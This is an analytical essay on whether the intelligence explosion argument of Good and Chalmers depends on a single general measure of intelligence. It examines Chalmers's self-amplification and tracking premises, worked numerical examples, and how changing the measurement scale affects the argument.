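# The generality thesis: can one measure of general intelligence carry the argument for an intelligence explosion?

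## The intelligence explosion argument and the measure it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines more intelligent than people design machines more intelligent than themselves, and those machines do the same, until the newest are far more intelligent than any human. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known argument for it in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers set it out in premises and a conclusion in 2010. The argument assumes the generality thesis, which is roughly that there is a single measure of intelligence such that systems with more of it are better at building intelligent systems and at many of the other things for which people value intelligence, such as science or medicine. Someone can expect very capable machines and still doubt that any one measure predicts both kinds of ability.

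### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the argument in only a few sentences; most of the paper is about how assemblies of neurons might produce thought. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

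The first step follows from the definition, because a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines, whatever intelligence turns out to be. The later steps are less secure, because each successor has to be "better" than the machine that designed it, and Good did not say in what respect. The argument needs every successor to be better both at designing machines, so that the series continues, and at other work such as physics and medicine, but improvement in one does not guarantee improvement in the other.

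An earlier, more concrete version shows how natural it is to treat the two together. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. For a small further percentage of the cost, they build one at the level of "the baby Newton". They educate this last machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought science would then develop explosively and medicine would make giant strides every month. He puts the lizard, the baby and Newton on one scale, where a high position brings skill in both machine design and medicine. Good considered that machines might meet a ceiling and remain merely very useful for jobs such as information retrieval. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling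 exists, but offered little support for this.

### Chalmers's premises and the induction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote the argument out formally so that opponents would have to say which step they reject. In his terminology, AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. There are three premises:

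1. The equivalence premise: there will be AI before long.
2. The extension premise: if there is AI, AI+ will come soon after.
3. The amplification premise: if there is AI+, AI++ will come soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest.

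Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, i.e. simulate its internal processes closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The extension premise depends on people reaching AI by a method they can keep improving. Brain emulation, for example, does not qualify, because beyond a certain point a more exact emulation is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning and artificial evolution to qualify, since people can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

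Chalmers uses Good's reasoning to support the amplification premise by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, which may be human, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. One system is significantly more intelligent than another when the difference is at least δ. Suppose that AI₁, being significantly more intelligent than AI₀, can create something significantly more intelligent than anything AI₀ can create. Since AI₀ could create AI₁, AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, that is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁. AI₂ is then significantly more intelligent than its own creator, so the same reasoning gives AI₃, and in general takes us from any AIₙ to an AIₙ₊₁. The series reaches AI++ if enough steps of this size cover the distance.

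Most of this is true by definition. The substantive assumption is that a significantly more intelligent system can create systems significantly more intelligent than any its creator could. Chalmers calls this a proportionality thesis, the thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

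If the thesis holds and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own illustration of diminishing returns, intelligence levels off about 21% above the start. Chalmers points out that it would be enough for the thesis to hold within some class of AI systems, for one particular value of δ, and over a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred.

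The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases may converge to a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that δ is fixed in advance, so the steps in his series cannot shrink. He is right about the definitions, but McDermott can still doubt that systems able to take the steps will keep appearing, as Chalmers grants. Chalmers was also mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions responding to his article concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since the argument's success may depend largely on it.

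The same reply contains a parody, suggested by a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences. A superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could teach still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone will accept this conclusion. One reason, which Chalmers gives, is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The parody is worded almost exactly like Good's argument, so the form of that argument cannot establish an explosion by itself. The case for machines must rest on some fact about intelligence and design that has no counterpart in teaching.

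### What the argument takes for granted about intelligence

Chalmers acknowledges that his version of the argument first assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Otherwise, the terms AI+ and AI++ have no meaning. He therefore adopts what he calls a simplifying assumption, that some measure gives an intelligence value to arbitrary systems.

This is a considerable assumption. If intelligence were a bundle of abilities that vary separately, a machine could surpass every human at some of them and fall below a child at others, and the question of whether it was AI+ would have no answer. A ranking of humans is not enough either, because the measure must also cover machines that people design and machines designed by other machines. Nobody can foresee how the latter will work, and Good asked about them, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The definition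 of AI++ requires more than an ordering, because it compares the size of two gaps (superintelligence to human, human to mouse), and an ordering contains no information about the size of gaps.

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use the term "linear model of intelligence" for the view that all intelligent beings have a place, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. They note that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on this model, but they prefer a nonlinear one, on which even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online defence of the notion, argues that human problem-solving is immensely more general than that of the chess computer Deep Blue, even though people cannot match the best chess programs at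 chess. This seems right, and it shows that some pairs of systems are easy to compare for generality. Generality may well come in degrees, but the intelligence explosion argument depends on comparisons all along the series of machines, including between two that are each broadly capable and good at different things.

The remaining assumption is that intelligence goes together with skill in design. The AI researcher Toby Walsh disputes this. He says believers in a singularity (another name for the intelligence explosion) confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence to do it. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that Chalmers's proof openly assumes the proportionality thesis. That is true, but it doesn't defend the assumption, so Walsh's distinction still stands. Walsh's example is weaker, however. He quotes Chalmers's remark that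 if people produce an AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. That remark concerns the extension premise, under which people may do the improving, and it doesn't require an AI good at ordinary tasks to be good at AI research. Walsh's objection applies to the amplification premise, which does require something of the kind.

### One measure, two jobs

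Good's reasoning thus relies on intelligence in two ways. More intelligent machines are better designers, which keeps the series going, and they are also supposed to be better at science, medicine, strategy and whatever else people hope for or fear from machines, which makes the outcome matter. A measure of intelligence can easily support one of these claims without supporting the other. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be so human-centred as to distort what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would be enormously significant. This is a fair defence of the explosion's significance, but it gives no reason to think that a measure chosen because people care about it also picks out the systems that are best at building their successors. A measure of skill in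 AI design has the opposite weakness. Increases in that skill might well lead to further increases, but the machines at the end of the series might be good for little except designing more machines.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, largely accepts Chalmers's analysis but observes that Chalmers avoids having to define intelligence by pointing to many capacities that correlate with it and might themselves explode. Hutter distinguishes numerical intelligence, a score such as IQ, from what people would intuitively regard as intelligence. Growth in a score matters only to the extent that something people recognise and value grows with it.

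The generality thesis is the claim that one measure, G, meets two conditions. Systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G, and they are also better at many different Hs, where H is any specific ability we care about, such as the ability to do science or to persuade people. (The letters are Chalmers's. G is not the same as the g factor of psychology, which summarises how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.) "Generality thesis" is a descriptive label that Chalmers does not use in setting out the argument, although he states both conditions with exact definitions and has a name for the assumption about design.

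In the superteacher parody, if each generation of teachers did train a better one, but "better" meant only better at training teachers, there would be a kind of teaching explosion, but schoolchildren would know no more chemistry than before.

### Three claims that the thesis does not contain

Whether human-level AI is coming is a separate question. Good guessed in 1962 that his machines would arrive in 1978, and his 1965 paper, as Chalmers reports, predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Those failed predictions count against Good as a forecaster, but they have no bearing on how G relates to design or to anything else. Likewise, a faithful emulation of one human brain would be AI in Chalmers's sense, but it would not show that any measure of human intelligence extends to machines built differently.

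The thesis also does not imply fast growth. It concerns what one generation of machines can do for the next, and a generation might last a week or a century. Chalmers's induction does not mention time, so to get "soon after" he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) remarks that Good's claim is most naturally understood as assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to artificial agents. He mentions the doubts about that concept but grants it for the sake of argument, and criticizes the assumed rate of growth instead. He calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, which is compatible with the generality thesis. His evidence that research yields less for the same effort as a field uses up its easier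 ideas is harder to reconcile with the thesis. If each generation of machines makes a smaller improvement than the last for this reason, then G does not bring a proportionate capacity to create more G, and half of the thesis is false.

Finally, the machines need not have minds like ours. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, so a system could qualify even if it were not conscious and did not really understand anything. Good took a similar view of motivation, observing that a homing missile behaves as if it had a goal, whether or not it feels anything. This makes the thesis easier to accept, since it needs no theory of consciousness. But including machines so unlike us also makes the thesis harder to support. The abilities that go together in people may do so because of how human brains develop and learn,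 and Chalmers warns that correlations found among humans need not hold among artificial systems.

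## How the argument runs on a capacity G in place of intelligence

Section 3 of Chalmers's paper, "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", is for readers who follow the induction but doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or who think the notion applies to people but not to machines. Chalmers replaces intelligence with cognitive capacities, which are specific abilities that one can compare between systems, such as the ability to program. The argument then needs a capacity G that makes systems better at creating systems with more G, and a capacity H that rises with G. In the earlier version, intelligence filled both roles.

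Separating the roles matters because most of what people hope for or fear from an explosion does not amplify itself. Chalmers's examples include skill in science and philosophy, the power to make weapons or to end wars, and happiness. Being happier does not in itself make a system better at building happy systems, so happiness will not explode unless it depends on some other capacity that does. Each such connection has to be examined separately, since a measure of intelligence might correlate closely with the ability to calculate and much less closely with wisdom.

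### The definitions

In Chalmers's terminology, a parameter assigns a positive real number to every cognitive system. A parameter G measures a capacity if it puts systems in the right order, so that G(a) is greater than G(b) exactly when system a has more of the capacity than system b. Only the order of the numbers matters, although Chalmers mentions that one might also require degrees of the parameter to match degrees of the capacity.

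He then defines two relations between parameters, strict tracking and loose tracking. G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) > G(b),

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

So a system with twice as much G has at least twice as much H, and one with 10% more G has at least 10% more H. G loosely tracks H if for every number y there is a number x such that all systems with G above x have H above y. Enough G therefore guarantees any given level of H, though the amount needed may be enormous. Chalmers adds that this must hold nonvacuously, meaning that some systems must have G above x. Otherwise, a G that never went above 5 would loosely track everything, because any claim about all systems with G above 5 would be true for lack of a counterexample.

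For any parameter G, a second parameter G′ measures a system's capacity to create systems with G. G′(x) is the highest value of G that x could give to a system it created. If the best machine that x could build would have a G of 1.1, then G′(x) is 1.1. H′ is defined the same way for H. Creation has to be fairly direct here. Chalmers observes that evolution might also count as a process in which less intelligent systems create more intelligent ones, but he sets it aside because it is indirect. If indirect creation counted, everything that our machines' machines ever built would count as our creation, and there might be no highest value of G that humans could create.

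A system is downstream from x if it stands at the end of a chain that begins with x, in which each system creates the next and each has more G than its creator. Finally, G is self-amplifying relative to x if two things are true:

- G′(x) > G(x), so x can create a system with more G than x has;
- G strictly tracks G′ in systems downstream from x.

The inequality starts the series, and strict tracking keeps it going. Strict tracking is equivalent to the condition that the ratio G′/G, the factor by which a system can exceed its own G in a machine it builds, never falls as G rises. If people can build a machine with 10% more G than they have, then every later machine in the series must be able to build one with at least 10% more G than its own.

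Chalmers notes that the starting point x need not be human, since a system far below human level could begin the series if it could improve itself. He cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" as a theoretical example, though nobody had implemented one when Chalmers was writing. His premises are about humans because he considers the human case the clearest one in practice.

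### The premises and the proof

The argument has two premises:

(i) G is a self-amplifying parameter, relative to us.

(ii) G loosely tracks the cognitive capacity H, downstream from us.

The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be G++ and H++, which are systems whose G and H are far above human levels.

To derive it, let AI₀ be us. By premise (i), G′(AI₀) is greater than G(AI₀), so we can create a system AI₁ with more G than we have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. (δ was a difference in the earlier version of the argument.) Since G strictly tracks G′, the capacity of AI₁ to create G exceeds ours by at least the same ratio:

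G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).

We were able to create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least as high as G(AI₁). It follows that

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).

So AI₁ can create a system AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and each later system, so after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. Because δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually exceeds any number.

That establishes G++ from premise (i) alone. H++ also needs premise (ii), which implies that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. The series will reach that level of G, and therefore that level of H.

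The proof is valid with one small repair, which is to count ourselves among the systems downstream from us. Chalmers does not state this assumption, but the first step needs it in order to apply strict tracking to AI₁ and AI₀.

It is harder to say who "we" are, because advanced AI systems are built by research groups that use computers and the published work of many other people. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a critical paper on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. Suppose that G(AI₀) is the G of one clever person, but G′(AI₀) is what the whole research community can create. The proof then requires that a machine slightly better than the person be slightly better than the community at building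 machines, which is hardly credible. Letting AI₀ be the community throughout is more consistent, but then AI₁ must have more G than an entire research community, which is a much higher threshold than surpassing any single human.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of economic growth with a condition similar to premise (i). The variable A is the level of AI technology. A's percentage growth rate rises when a 1% rise in A makes A increase more than 1% faster, and there is an explosion if this remains true as A grows without limit. With two other variables held fixed, the model gives an explosion if and only if a single number for returns, r*, is greater than 1. Chalmers's condition is slightly less demanding because it requires a 1% rise in G to bring at least a 1% rise in G′. If it brings exactly 1%, G grows by a constant percentage each generation,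 which is enough for G++, but constant percentage growth in A is not an explosion in the model.

The same model shows how a condition like premise (i) can fail. The response of research capacity to better technology is the smaller of two numbers. The first measures the growth of effective compute (computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the software), and the second measures how quickly machines take over the research tasks that so far only humans can do. Excellent machines will therefore not produce an explosion if people still do some indispensable part of the work slowly. Even when the condition holds, it establishes only the equivalent of G++, because growth in A does not guarantee growth in any particular H.

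### How much H comes with a given amount of G

Premise (ii) allows H to fall far behind G. If G and H both equal 1 at the human level, and each generation has exactly 10% more G than the last, G passes 100 in the forty-ninth generation, as before, and 1,000 in the seventy-third. The table shows H under three invented relations between H and G.

| Generation | G | H = G^(2/3) | H = log₂(1 + G) | H = 2G/(1 + G) |
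|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 49 | 107 | 22.5 | 6.8 | 1.98 |
| 73 | 1,051 | 103 | 10.0 | 1.998 |
| 728 | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 100.1 | just under 2 |

Chalmers gives an example in which a 100-fold increase in H requires a 1,000-fold increase in G, which fits the relation H = G^(2/3). Under this relation, H reaches 100 only 24 generations after G does, and it seems fair to say that both have exploded.

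The logarithmic relation supports the argument less well. For H to be 100, 1 + G has to be 2¹⁰⁰, so G has to be about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which takes 728 generations. G still loosely tracks H, because a logarithm has no upper limit, so both premises are true and the conclusion follows. But after the first few dozen generations H gains only about 0.14 per generation, which is steady growth rather than an explosion. Loose tracking guarantees that H will eventually be very high, but not that it will grow nearly as fast as G.

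If H = 2G/(1 + G), then H never doubles, no matter how many generations follow. No amount of G guarantees an H above 2, so loose tracking fails, and there is an explosion in G that leaves H below twice the human level. This case also exposes a difference between Chalmers's definition and his paraphrase of it. He says that loose tracking requires only that a large enough increase in G can always produce "some small increase in H". Here a larger G always does produce a slightly larger H, but the increases shrink towards nothing. The formal definition excludes such a case, and the argument needs it to. (How quickly a capacity appears to grow depends partly on the scale, and by Chalmers's definition G tracks a capacity if it tracks any one of the parameters that measure it.)

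### Assuming less

Chalmers thinks that his premises ask for more than the conclusion requires, and he suggests several ways to weaken them.

One option is to restrict the argument to systems of a certain type, φ, perhaps a family of architectures. G and H then need to go together only in φ-systems, not in every possible machine or even every machine we might build. But G must strictly track the capacity to create φ-systems with G, because if the best successor a φ-system could build were of some other type, we could infer nothing about it from the correlations found in φ-systems. One could even define φ as the type of system in which H keeps pace with G. Premise (ii) would then be true by definition, but the difficulty would move to premise (i), which would now claim that systems in which H keeps pace with G can always build better systems in which it still does.

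It is also enough for G to loosely track H′, the capacity to create systems with H. Chalmers's example is happiness. He finds it implausible that good designers are happy, but somewhat more plausible that they can create happy systems. The machines in the main series might then be miserable or have no feelings, while happy machines appeared as offshoots that played no part in designing the next generation. This requires that the designers choose to build happy machines and that H′ is easier to raise than H. The second condition may hold for only some capacities.

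Even if G does not amplify itself alone, G and H (or G and H′) may be jointly self-amplifying, meaning that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. For example, programming ability might help little in building better programmers unless scientific judgement improved too, but the two together might still sustain a series.

Finally, the series of generations can be finite, which makes the argument considerably easier to accept because nobody has to believe that machines can improve without limit. G has to be self-amplifying for only log_δ 100 generations if G++ means a 100-fold increase in G, or log_δ 1000 if H++ requires a 1,000-fold increase in G. With 10% steps, these are the 49 and 73 generations in the table. But anyone who relies on a finite series needs an estimate of how much H a given amount of G will bring, and loose tracking does not provide one. Chalmers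 suggests a limit of a hundred generations for the earlier version of the argument, and in the logarithmic example H is still below 14 at that point.

Chalmers says that other weakenings are possible, and an easy one to find is that the factor G′/G need only stay above some fixed number greater than 1. Suppose people can build a machine with 10% more G than they have, but that machine and all its successors can make improvements of only 5%. The factor has fallen, so G does not strictly track G′ and premise (i) is false, but G still grows 100-fold in 94 generations. Refuting the argument would therefore take evidence that returns keep diminishing, not just that they diminish for a while.

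### Structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles

Chalmers condenses his analysis into the formula "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and he names an obstacle for each term.

Structural obstacles are reasons why there might be no interesting self-amplifying capacity, which would make premise (i) false. Human beings may already be at or near an upper limit, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there. Higher levels may exist that people cannot create systems to reach. In this case, a failure of takeoff, G′(AI₀) is not greater than G(AI₀). Returns may also diminish, which would contradict strict tracking. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Finally, a process of small improvements might get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse. Chalmers replies that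 there are an enormous number of directions in which to improve, and that designers, unlike evolution, can see a promising region some distance away and leap to it.

The correlation obstacle is the possibility that a capacity amplifies itself but increases few or none of the interesting capacities. Premise (ii) would then be false for most of the Hs that people care about. Chalmers calls the extent of the correlations "a substantive open question". He suspects that enough capacities will correlate to make an explosion interesting, mainly because he expects design capacities to correlate more strongly with H′ than with H, but the paper gives little support for this suspicion.

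Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, leave both premises true. They can be situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, or motivational, as when people or machines decide not to build successors. Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious kind of obstacle, and motivational defeaters the most likely.

It is not always clear whether an obstacle is a defeater or a limit on capacity. If a machine knows how to build a better one but cannot get enough computing power, we can say that it has the capacity and the shortage is a defeater, or that it never had the capacity and G′ is lower than we thought. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry and says that this will not matter much for his purposes. But the more shortages we count as defeaters, the easier it is to accept premise (i), and the less we learn from the conclusion that there will be an explosion "absent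 defeaters".

### Choosing G

The formal argument holds for any G and H that satisfy the premises, so applying it requires finding such a pair. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. He finds it "not unreasonable" to think that people can create systems that program better than people do, that those systems can create still better programmers, and that various reasoning abilities improve along with programming. He also uses this example to illustrate the correlation obstacle, since programming ability might increase enormously without any increase in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace.

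What the argument still has to show depends on how broadly one defines G. If G is skill in designing AI systems, premise (i) is plausible, but the definition doesn't connect G with medicine or diplomacy, so the argument must still show that high G brings high ability in other fields. If G is instead an average over many abilities, including medicine and diplomacy, those abilities unsurprisingly tend to be high when G is high, but self-amplification then needs an argument. Designing AI is at most one of the abilities in the average, and a system could have a much higher average than its creator while being no better at designing AI.

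An average doesn't guarantee breadth either. If G is the average of ten abilities that all stand at 1, and one of them alone rises to 991, G rises to 100. Defining G as the lowest of the ten would solve this problem, because every ability would then be at least as high as G, and G would loosely track all ten. But premise (i) would become very demanding, because each system would have to be able to build a successor whose weakest ability, whichever it was, exceeded the system's own weakest ability by at least a constant percentage.

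Fodor comes close to this diagnosis in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, the first in a series of posts about Bostrom's book. He argues that Bostrom changes the meaning of "intelligence" in the middle of an argument. The word means the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks when Bostrom claims that a superintelligence would be better than people at improving AI, but it means a quantity on a single dimension, something like IQ, when he claims that the improvements would lead to exponential growth. Fodor thinks this leaves Bostrom with a dilemma. If intelligence is a mixture of distinct abilities, there may be no single variable whose growth drives further growth. If it is one general quantity, a system might have a great deal of it, reason abstractly and pass IQ tests, and still be useless at building better AIs. Fodor rates a quick takeoff as highly unlikely on the first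 conception and likely on the second, and he rates the acquisition of a wide range of "superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation, the other way round. He concedes that these ratings are vague and subjective.

Chalmers's formal argument avoids the charge of changing the meaning of a word, because G and H are separate from the start. In discussing the proportionality thesis, he also grants that more intelligent systems need not be better designers, and in discussing the correlation obstacle, he grants that better designers need not be better at other things. He does not point out that choosing G to avoid one of these difficulties tends to produce the other. This doesn't refute the argument, since a single G might well satisfy both premises, but it does mean that one cannot combine evidence about design skill for premise (i) with evidence about average ability for premise (ii).

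A reader commenting under Fodor's post calls the single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. This is a good reply to one part of the dilemma. It is the same idea as joint self-amplification, in which several quantities can grow exponentially together if each contributes to the growth of the others. But the reply shows only that a mixture of abilities could feed on itself. It doesn't establish that the abilities involved in building AI do strengthen one another in this way, which depends on the particular abilities.

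Thorstad shows how easily evidence about one G can be mistaken for evidence about another. In support of proportionality, Chalmers remarks that a relatively small difference in design capacities between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average human led to a large difference in what they designed, namely "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this equivocates between intelligence and design capacity, since he thinks plenty of people alive at the time surpassed Turing in intelligence but could not design intelligent systems nearly as well. Thorstad then tries the remedy from section 3 and replaces intelligence with design capacity throughout. The example would now have to show that a small advantage in design capacity led to systems with much greater design capacity. Thorstad seems right that it is not obvious that the systems Turing designed had any design capacity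 at all, or that Turing's advantage over the average person was small. Self-amplification is more plausible when G is design capacity, but Turing's case does nothing to establish it.

### Hutter's complaint about the missing definition

Hutter remarks, partly as a complaint, that Chalmers avoids defining intelligence. As Hutter reconstructs it, the argument assumes that something like intelligence exists and concludes that intelligence might explode because the capacities that correlate with it might.

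Hutter's description is inaccurate as an account of section 3. The formal argument there requires G to be self-amplifying and H to rise with it. It neither assumes that intelligence exists nor draws a conclusion about it. The proof is valid whether or not G or H counts as intelligence, so it does not need a definition of intelligence. Hutter's description is closer to the earlier version of the argument, where Chalmers assumes an intelligence measure without specifying it.

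Hutter also complains that Chalmers's argument does not show what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like. He asks what an intelligence explosion would mean to people watching from outside if a highly advanced virtual world looked like random noise to them. The formal argument partly answers this. If H is the ability to cure diseases, for example, outsiders could see whether anyone is being cured. But "there will be H++" has no content until someone specifies H. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers does not respond to the complaint about definition. On the related question of separating greater speed from greater intelligence, he does say that one could distinguish faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulate which counts as an increase in intelligence.

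Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so we can test whether a definition would help. The corresponding measure, Υ, is a system's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, giving more weight to simpler ones. Υ lies between 0 and 1, and the highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can fully implement.

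If G is Υ, premise (i) is false as it stands, because Υ has a ceiling and the series cannot continue for ever. The version with finitely many generations might survive, depending on where humans are on the scale. If they score 0.001, then 49 generations of 10% improvements would bring machines to about 0.1, still well below the ceiling. If they score 0.5, nothing can ever be twice as intelligent as a human. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top but says he cannot rule it out.

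Hutter's definition is precise and general, but it does not establish premise (ii) either. Υ is an average, so a system may raise its score a good deal without improving at a particular H that carries little weight. Designing AI may be one such H, so even below the ceiling one would have to show separately that systems with more Υ are proportionately better at creating systems with Υ.

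## Scales on which intelligence could be measured

Premise (i) of the formal argument requires a system with twice as much G to be at least twice as good at creating G. This is meaningful only if ratios of G are meaningful, and many useful scales don't have meaningful ratios. For example, a day at 20 °C is warmer than a day at 10 °C but not twice as warm, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. Temperature ratios are meaningful only on a scale that starts at absolute zero. Intelligence has no agreed zero or unit, and ranking systems by intelligence doesn't provide either.

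### How a change of scale breaks premise (i)

Suppose the best machine any system can build has 10% more G than the system itself, so that G′ = 1.1G. Suppose also that systems a and b have G values of 10 and 20. Replacing every value with its base-10 logarithm keeps the systems in the same order, so by Chalmers's definition the new parameter measures the same capacity.

| | System a | System b | Ratio of b to a |
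|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| G′ | 11 | 22 | 2 |
| log G | 1 | 1.301 | 1.301 |
| log G′ | 1.041 | 1.342 | 1.289 |

Strict tracking holds on the original scale, where both ratios are 2, but fails on the logarithmic scale, where 1.289 is less than 1.301. Each system can still build exactly the same machines as before. On the logarithmic scale, each generation adds a fixed 0.041 to the score instead of a fixed percentage, so the ratio of a new machine's score to its builder's falls towards 1. The weaker version of the premise, which requires only that this ratio stay above some fixed number greater than 1, therefore fails too. Scores still rise without limit, but starting from system a, a 100-fold rise takes 2,392 generations instead of 49.

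Moving the zero can cause the same problem. If we subtract 5 from every score, the two systems score 5 and 15 and can build machines that score 6 and 17. The ratio between the systems is then 3, while the ratio between their machines is 2.83. Multiplying every score by a constant is harmless. Squaring every score also preserves strict tracking, but it turns steps of 10% into steps of 21%.

A change of scale can also make a false premise true. Suppose the first machine has a score G of 1, and each machine can build a successor that closes half the gap between its creator's score and 1.2. The scores run 1, 1.1, 1.15, 1.175 and never reach 1.2, so returns clearly diminish. Now define S = 0.2/(1.2 − G). The same machines score 1, 2, 4, 8, so S amplifies itself perfectly, doubling each generation and exceeding a billion by the thirtieth. On the original scale, these machines still score less than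 20% above the first. We can do the same for any endless series in which each machine ranks above its creator, by giving the nth machine a score of 1.1ⁿ.

Premise (ii) has the same weakness. In the earlier example of an H that never doubles, H = 2G/(1 + G), the quantity H/(2 − H) ranks all systems in the same order as H and equals G. Read literally, Chalmers's definition requires G to track only one of the parameters that measure a capacity, so G does track this capacity.

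### Chalmers's appeal to intuitive measures

Chalmers notes that if the argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepts only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones for the conclusion to keep its usual meaning, that there will be AI far more intelligent than humans. If superintelligence is defined as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, the measure must be one on which a system that scores that multiple would intuitively count as superintelligent.

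This answer rules out S, because nobody would call a machine superintelligent for being slightly less than 20% better than its remote ancestor. It also shows that the premises' failure on a logarithmic scale doesn't refute the argument. The argument needs only one parameter for which the premises are true and a 100-fold rise would plainly amount to superintelligence.

But intuition is compatible with many scales. In Chalmers's comparison, AI++ must exceed the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Suppose the mouse scores 10 and the human 100. The gap is 90, so AI++ begins at 190. On a logarithmic scale, the mouse scores 1 and the human 2, so AI++ begins at 3, which is 1,000 on the original scale. If each generation scores 10% higher than the last on the original scale, starting from the human level, the series reaches the first threshold in 7 generations and the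 second in 25. Both scales fit everything that most people would say about mice and humans, and it is hard to see which intuition could decide between them.

The problem is worse for proportionality. Chalmers thinks that 10% increases in capacities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to increases well above 10% in the next generation. People may have firm views about which of two physicists is better, but hardly anyone has a view about whether the better one is 10% or 60% more intelligent. Without such a view, they can't say whether her students' advantage is proportionate to hers.

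### Ord on what survives a change of scale

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) separates two problems with measuring intelligence. The first is that people disagree about what it is. For example, the AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency in learning new skills, which makes it capability per unit of input (such as training data) rather than capability itself. The second is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, it would still be unclear which numbers to assign to them. Ord considers this second problem much less widely recognised.

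Ord's example is the Elo rating used in chess, which is based on the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, every player has a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength 3 has 3 to 1 odds of beating a player of strength 1. An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, adjusted by some constants to resemble an older rating system. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their strength has grown roughly exponentially. Ord doubts that there is a settled answer as to which describes their progress better.

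To find out what does not depend on such choices, Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. A measure and its logarithm are similar, but G and G/(1 + G) are not, because G/(1 + G) stays below 1 however large G becomes. The next table shows how rescaling G affects several claims that might be true of an endless series of machines.

| Claim on the original scale | On a logarithmic scale | On a bounded scale such as G/(1 + G) |
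|---|---|---|
| Each machine has more G than its creator | Still true | Still true |
| Enough G guarantees any given level of H | Still true | Still true |
| G grows by at least a fixed percentage each generation | May be false | False in the long run |
| G grows faster than exponentially over time | May be false | False in the long run |
| G eventually exceeds every finite number | Still true | False |
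| G becomes infinite at a finite date | Still true | False |

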